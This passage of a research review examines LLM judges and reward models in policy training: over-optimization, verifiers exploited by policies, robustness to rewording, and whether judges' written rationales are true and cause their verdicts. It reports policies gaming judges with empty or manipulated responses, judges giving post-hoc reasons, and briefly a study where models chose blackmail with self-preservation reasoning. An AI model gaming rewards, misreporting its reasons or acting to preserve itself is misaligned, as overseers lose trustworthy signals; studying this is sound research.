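A policy could also lose variety and still be rated highly. When both the policy and the judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line. That policy also repeated lines more often than its reasoning counterpart. The reference compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise a policy for reusing the same material across all its stories.

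The ratings were unstable. In a comparison of trained and untrained reasoning judges, the trained judge's policy was 163 points ahead at step 450 and 41 points behind at step 460. That 204-point swing is larger than the average gap between the two kinds of judge. Averaging the five best ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Each setting had only one training run, so the intervals in the table leave out variation between runs.

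The experiment covered only creative writing and included no scalar reward model. The answer-only judge is a rough substitute for one, since it reads two stories at once. *RRC* did train policies with scalar models, and those policies scored 1 to 3 points lower than policies trained with a reasoning judge's usual reward.

### The opposite result with a reasoning reference

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general requests, and their reasoning judges performed better. Their reference model was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges to predict those scores.

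The judges without reasoning were trained on the scores alone, with supervised learning. Most of the reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the reference's rationales, then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that fell as the squared error of the score rose. Each judge was then used to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, by GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy's reward was the judge's probability-weighted mean score, which avoids most ties.

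The agreement figures in this table use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policy's rating from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Over-optimized |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Over-optimized |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Over-optimized |
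| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Static agreement again did not predict the outcome. Training against the judge with the highest agreement, which used rubrics, led to over-optimization. Training against the 4B reasoning judge did not, even though its agreement was nearly the lowest. All the policies earned close to the maximum reward from their own judges, so developers watching only the training reward would have seen no difference.

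A larger judge without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it either. Reasoning helped less when it was short or the judge was small. A judge that wrote 43 tokens on average led to more severe over-optimization than one that wrote 200, and both did worse than the 8B judge in the table, which wrote 982. Policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge also declined, though less than those trained against its counterpart without reasoning.

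Pairwise judges gave the same result. An 8B judge agreed with the reference on 94.8% of pairs when it reasoned and 90.0% when it did not, and only the policy trained against the judge without reasoning was over-optimized. Training with pairwise judges took about six times as long, so Liu, Yu and colleagues tried only one policy.

The rising ratings don't mean that the policies improved, because empty or manipulated responses can mislead judges. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from one highly rated policy and found that they had earned their ratings this way. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of ArenaHard, GPT-4.1 gave that policy a score of 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. By any sensible measure of quality, this policy was also over-optimized, but the reference did not detect it.

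In both experiments, the better-rated policies were trained against judges that matched the reference in whether they reasoned or gave only an answer, which makes the headline results easier to reconcile. The reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did poorly in both experiments. Only the judges that had imitated the reference's rationales avoided a decline, perhaps because they had copied its weaknesses along with its standards, so that a policy that learned to exploit such a judge would also exploit the reference.

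### Verifying answers in mathematics

Mathematics offers a more reliable standard, because training problems come with known answers. Developers often use a program to reward a policy when its final answer matches the known one. The program rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some correct ones that are written differently, such as 45° for π/4. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could recognize these answers as correct without being exploited by the policy.

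In their set-up, the program checks each answer first, and a language model rechecks the ones the program rejects. The model is given the known answer, so it only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy with this combination, using GRPO on two sets of problems, DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1. The last two columns give the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at its best point in training. Its average accuracy before training was 41.0%.

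| Second verifier | Share of wrongly rejected answers it recovers | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Untrained 1.5B reasoning model | 49% | 57.3 | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 62% | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 86% | 57.0 | 60.6 |

The first three verifiers a developer might try after the plain program all write out their reasoning. Fine-tuning made the 1.5B model better at recognising correct answers, but the policy trained with it did worse. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the policy's reward rose sharply while a separate check by GPT-4o showed its answers getting worse, and its accuracy then collapsed. The table understates this decline because it reports each policy's best result.

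The same thing happened outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues trained policies on general science questions and tested them on GPQA. Accuracy was 36.4% before training, 41.4% after training with the program alone, and 45.0% with General-verifier added. With the fine-tuned model, accuracy was 35.9%, slightly lower than before training.

They also trained a policy with xVerify, a 3B model. They call it discriminative, but it is comparable to an answer-only judge because, unlike the other verifiers in this test, it gives its verdict without reasoning. Throughout training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's check. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% and was still at its highest in the final steps. The best policy trained on the same problems with another verifier scored 20.4%.

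Huang and colleagues recommend direct verdicts based on this result and a separate test of how easily verifiers are misled. The training evidence for that recommendation is weak. A lead of 1.3 points on AIME is less than half a problem, and xVerify is twice the size of the other verifiers and was trained on different data. Two of the three reasoning verifiers also showed no sign of over-optimization, so writing out the reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to it. The untrained one may have avoided it only because the policy was too weak to exploit the verifier, as the researchers suspect.

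A verifier that is given the correct answer also has an easier task than most reward models, so these results may not carry over to judging an essay or a proof with no reference solution.

### Typos, rewording and translation

Policy training can expose a reward model to inputs unlike those in its benchmark, and so can users' typing errors and policies that express the same content in different styles. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect 26 reward models on RM-Bench.

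The experiment used five kinds of changes to the prompts, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five to the responses, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding Markdown or translating the text. For each pair of responses, the model's confidence in the better one, $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, was calculated before and after the change. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. If confidence falls by 0.06 on average and the standard deviation is 0.2, the effect size is 0.3. A statistical test then shows whether a loss that large could easily be due to chance.

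On chat, translation did the most damage, significantly lowering the confidence of 18 of the 21 scalar models, with effect sizes from 0.23 to 0.74. It also lowered the confidence of all three generative models, but with effect sizes of only 0.14 to 0.24. Replacing words with synonyms also harmed most of the models, which suggests that the models rely too much on particular words. Changes to mathematics and code did much less harm.

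Generative models were more robust only in some respects. Among the scalar models, only the three largest, with 27 or 34 billion parameters, had no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes. Among the generative models, Qwen2.5-72B lost confidence under two changes, Llama-3.1-70B under three and Qwen3-8B under five. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that leads the static benchmarks, lost confidence under six, but the Qwen3 version, trained on the same data, lost confidence under only two.

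This is a poor test of the two designs. The generative models were ordinary chat models with no training as judges, and two of them were far larger than any of the scalar models. They were prompted to write a short explanation and to ignore style, formatting, length and language, which most of the changes to the responses altered. Scalar models can't be given that instruction. Zang and colleagues also note that their measure suits continuous scores better than pairwise verdicts, and a judge's confidence tends to become extreme after the judge writes an explanation.

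They then tested whether these losses of confidence matter in training. They chose five reward models with small losses and five with large ones, and used each to train two policies from the same 8B Llama model, one on clean data and the other on prompts and responses with the changes. GPT-5 compared the two policies, with instructions to ignore style. The larger a reward model's loss of confidence, the more often the policy trained on changed data lost to the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

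Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely, and ten reward models is a small sample. The comparison also measures only how much worse the changes make a policy, so a reward model could do well even if both policies trained with it were equally bad.

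## Whether the written rationale is sound and explains the verdict

Verdict-only rewards leave the quality of the rationale unchecked. A rationale can be poor in several ways, so four questions need separate answers:

1. Are the stated reasons true?
2. Do they match the reasons people give?
3. Do they support the verdict?
4. Did they cause the verdict?

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the answers can differ. A user wants ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and sets a "count limit 100". Response A has four ads with hashtags and never names the product. Response B has three ads that name the product, labeled in a heading as fewer than 100 characters, but leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

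The human expert preferred B, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini. According to o3-mini, B is better because it mentions the limit, uses emoji and labels its options. According to o3, A breaks the limit and omits the product's name, which matters more than B's omission.

o3-mini's point about the limit is true, since B's heading does mention it. Whether o3's point is true depends on how one reads the request. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters if the hashtags count, but the user didn't say what the 100 refers to, and the four ads together have only 65 words.

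The expert's reasons were the missing name, the hashtags, the length of A's ads and the idea missing from B. o3 gave three of these reasons and o3-mini gave none. o3-mini's point about the heading was true, but it gives B little support because a heading doesn't prove that the ads below it are short. o3's reasons support B better if the missing name and the length of A's ads matter more than the idea missing from B.

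None of this shows why either model chose B. o3 might have chosen B for its layout and then written good reasons for the choice. A rationale is faithful in the strict sense only if its stated reasons contributed to the verdict. To test this, a researcher has to change something, such as the rationale, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues measure rationale consistency, which is how well a judge's reasons match an annotator's. They used HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into reasons that each made one concrete point, and left out general remarks. The researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons.

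The judge lists its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another language model then rates how well each one matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't match several. The judge scores $S/n$ on the case, where $S$ is the highest total rating that this rule allows and $n$ is the number of human reasons. In the ad example, o3 scores 3/4 and o3-mini scores 0. Rationale consistency is the average of these scores over all cases.

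Across 19 models, accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together. However, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. Even the strongest models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead. The models also ranked in much the same order on 207 creative-writing cases from other annotators. But a stable score doesn't necessarily measure soundness. A judge that gives three matching reasons and two others gets the same score whether the other two are true or false. A low score doesn't prove bad reasoning either, because two people can prefer the same response for different reasons.

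Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Their results show that a model can give wrong reasons for a correct verdict, but don't suggest any such strategy.

*R-Align* (2026) instead counts correct verdicts whose rationale misses the main reasons in a reference explanation. Even an 8B judge trained to match such explanations missed those reasons in 22% to 35% of its correct verdicts on three benchmarks.

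### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO, using a reward that multiplies the correctness of the verdict by the quality of the reasons:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The sum is larger when the matching reasons come first. Suppose the verdict is correct and the judge matches three of the four human reasons. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or 0.69, if the matches are in positions 1, 2 and 4 of the judge's list, and 0.36 if they are in positions 3, 4 and 5. A correct verdict with no matching reasons scores 0, as does any wrong verdict.

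The comparison judges had the same base models and training procedure but earned a reward only for the verdict:

| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The paper claims the best results on both benchmarks, but its comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model that scores higher on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, the larger judge gets 12 more of the 350 pairs right than that model.

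Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward and nearly disappeared under the combined one. Both kinds of judge earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who monitored only that reward would have missed the decline.

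Most of the improvement in rationales did not carry over to creative writing, where rationale consistency was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after verdict-only training and 0.25 after training with the combined reward. This suggests that much of the gain on HelpSteer3 came from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

Rewarding the judge only for its reasons also failed. The reward didn't depend on the verdict, so the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. A judge can therefore give good reasons and still reach a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

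Part of the accuracy gain may come from fewer ties in GRPO. When all the sampled verdicts for a pair are correct, only the combined reward separates the samples, so the judge gets more training signal from the same data.

*EnGRICH* reran this method with other base models and found smaller or no gains. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the method scored 65.9 with Qwen3-4B, the same as verdict-only training. With Gemma3-12B it scored 66.6, compared with 67.4 for verdict-only training. But the method could train only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while verdict-only training used all 60,000, so the test doesn't show which is better on equal data.

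### Supervision without a human explanation for every case

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object that a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid. Their method, DECERT, needs no reference explanations. It scores each rationale on three properties:

- **Soundness.** A program splits the rationale into claims. A language model checks whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise.
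- **Coverage.** A language model lists up to six important issues without seeing the rationale, and DECERT checks how many of them the rationale addresses correctly.
- **Decision support.** DECERT checks whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support uses a fixed weight for each criterion. For general requests, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale for Response B in the ad example shows that B follows instructions better and is clearer, that A is more complete, and that the two are equally correct. The support for B is then 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.25, or 0.20. If the rationale leaves out clarity, DECERT assumes the worst case for B, which is that A is clearer. The support then becomes 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.25, or −0.10, so the remaining reasons no longer guarantee the verdict.

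The overall score is the geometric mean of the three properties, so a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another. Sun and colleagues used this score to build pairs of better and worse judgments for DPO. A judgment with a correct verdict always ranks above one with a wrong verdict. When every sampled verdict was correct, they paired the judgment that had the best rationale with the one that had the worst.

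In the trained judges' rationales, the share of reasons whose conclusions don't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The rationales also became more like human ones, although training used no human explanations. Their score on a measure similar to the one in Wang, Liu and colleagues' reward rose from 0.21 to 0.26. DECERT can still approve a poor rationale if the language models checking it make mistakes.

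*EnGRICH* uses human critiques for some cases and extends what it learns from them to the rest. Its MetaCritic has two parts, one that writes the key points a good critique should cover and one that marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's quality is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three of four points scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it misstates it. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a bonus proportional to $q$ for a correct one. A correct verdict with an unexpected reason therefore keeps most of its reward, unlike in Wang, Liu and colleagues' scheme.

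When all the sampled verdicts for a pair are wrong, the judge is shown the key points and their marks, but not the correct verdict, and revises one of its critiques. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original, and the judge can learn from the difference. MetaCritic also keeps learning during training, adjusting its key points so that they rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

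STEP-GRM, developed by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, supervises two stages of a rubric-based judgment. To improve the choice of criteria, the judge model processes its judgment again with a reference rubric in its input, and training reinforces the words that the reference makes more likely. To improve the verdict on each criterion, a separate model, called the probe, compares the responses on that criterion alone, without being given the judge's final choice. A judge that picks Response A and then awards A every criterion therefore loses reward wherever the probe's verdict differs.

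Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested both stages against human feedback from HelpSteer3:

| Training | Correct final choices | Match with human criteria | Correct verdicts on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Then rewarded for the final choice | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
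| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Once again, rewarding only the final choice improved the choices but made the reasons worse. The reference rubrics mainly improved the criteria, while the probe mainly improved the verdicts on those criteria.

RIGHTDIFF, from Chen, Huang and colleagues, supervises the list of differences that the judge writes before its rubric. The judge has to separate important differences, such as a factual error, from superficial ones, such as length, and base its rubric on the important ones. As in Wang, Liu and colleagues' method, a correct verdict earns a reward only to the extent that the judge's reasons match the reference evidence.

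The accuracy gains over verdict-only training from the same base model were moderate:

| Method | Base model | Benchmarks averaged | Verdict only | With supervised reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECERT | Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| DECERT | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | Seven benchmarks | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B | Seven benchmarks | 67.4 | 70.3 |
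| STEP-GRM | Qwen3-4B | RewardBench, RM-Bench | 78.3 | 79.7 |

DECERT's averages look low partly because Sun and colleagues count a JudgeBench pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. All three methods give the judge extra information, from human critiques or from other language models. That information could raise accuracy even if the soundness of the rationale had no effect.

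### Whether the reasons cause the verdict

The measures above test truth, agreement and support, but they cannot show that a judge chose a response for the reasons it gave. Few tests check whether a reward model's stated reasons caused its verdict.

Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed to match. The Llama judge's rationale did so in 64.5% of cases before DECERT training and 88.9% after it. These results show that the rationale depends on the response, but not that the verdict depends on the rationale. Sun and colleagues say that their analyses don't establish faithfulness to the model's underlying decision process.

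In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), a judge writes down its evidence, and a second call to the model gives a verdict from that record without seeing the responses. Across two proprietary judges and three datasets, this setup lowered agreement with human preferences and made the verdicts depend more on the order of the responses. Asking for the evidence and the verdict in one call, with the responses still in view, did not have the same effect.

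One explanation is that judges normally rely on things in the responses that they don't write down. But the procedure also adds a model call and separates collecting evidence from making the decision, and the experiment doesn't show which change made the results worse.

Ordinary voting provides some causal evidence too. When a judge samples ten rationales for the same input, its computation is identical until the first sampled word. If seven rationales end in a verdict for A and three in a verdict for B, the difference must come from the sampled text. The stated reasons may not be the part that matters, though, since an early sentence that calls B better could be enough to change the verdict. When all ten verdicts agree, the comparison provides no evidence about whether the text affected the verdict.

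*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) changes a model's internal activations instead of its text. The researchers could flip the verdicts of generative judges, for example, by copying in activations from a run on an altered input. They ran these interventions on 41 judges and 5 scalar reward models. They say the interventions show which internal signals can influence a verdict, but not which ones the judge used to form it.

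More direct tests exist for language models in other tasks. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven models decide legal cases and name the statute or precedent behind each decision. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. When the researchers replaced that authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same, the verdict changed in at most 22% of cases on one benchmark and between 30% and 77% on the other three. Some verdicts may rightly stay the same, because the facts alone can decide a case, but naming the right authority was still weak evidence that the decision depended on it.

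*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning began. Pushing the activations towards a different answer often made the model give that answer, sometimes with invented facts or with reasons that didn't lead to it. But predicting an answer early doesn't show that the model has settled on it. In the arithmetic tests of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the answer the model's own output layer favoured kept changing and usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

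A direct way to test whether a reason affects a reward model's verdict is to remove it from the rationale, let the model continue writing, and compare the verdicts. A model may repeat a deleted point a few lines later, so *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples the rest of the text until the point no longer appears, then measures the effect on the outcome. It found that when models chose blackmail in a test scenario, their sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the choice. The same procedure could show whether o3 would still prefer Response B without its point about the missing name.

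### Does a flawed rationale matter if the verdict is right?

Whether the rationale is sound and explains the verdict makes no difference to a single training step. Two judges that return the same scores or choices have the same effect on the policy, whatever they wrote beforehand. Developers already accept scalar models, which give no reasons, based on their verdicts.

The argument from transfer is that a shortcut that gives the right verdict on one response may give the wrong one on the next. A judge that accepts a heading as proof of length will be right about the ad, but a policy trained with that judge could learn to add the heading to ads of any length, which would be over-optimization.

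Results from policy training give this argument some support. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one policy with their combined-reward judge and another with the verdict-only judge. The combined-reward policy scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of the newer ArenaHard, compared with 62.0% for the verdict-only policy. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In *EnGRICH*, the policy trained with the critique-supervised judge also outscored the one trained with the verdict-only judge by 2.2 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks.

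But the judges with better reasons were also more accurate, and accuracy alone might explain the better policies. Testing this would require judges with equal accuracy but different rationale quality, such as o3 and o3-mini.

Better critiques don't always bring better verdicts. *EnGRICH* tested one judge trained without letting MetaCritic's key points improve, and another trained without the reward for critique quality. The first judge wrote critiques closer to human ones, but its average accuracy was lower, at 66.7 compared with 68.2.

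Auditors need rationales that are true and that explain the verdict, regardless of the policy. People who read a rationale to find out why a response lost will be misled if the reasons are false, and they may fix the wrong thing if the reasons are true but had no effect on the verdict. Errors also matter when the critique itself is put to use, for example to revise answers. *EnGRICH* gave critiques to two other models to guide their revisions, and critiques from its judge led to larger improvements than those from the baseline judges.

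Defenders of written rationales reply that a scalar model gives no reasons to check. Researchers noticed the rise in one-sided praise only because the judge's reasons were in writing, and a scalar model could have learned a similar shortcut without leaving a trace. Written reasons help readers find false claims and gaps in an argument. They help less in finding what caused the verdict, because a plausible rationale can hide a shortcut, while a bare score at least comes with no misleading explanation.

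People can also test a scalar model by editing the response. If adding only the name "Tips" to the ads in Response A raises its score, the model's score depends on the name. The same test works on a judge that writes critiques, and people can use its rationale to choose which edits to try.
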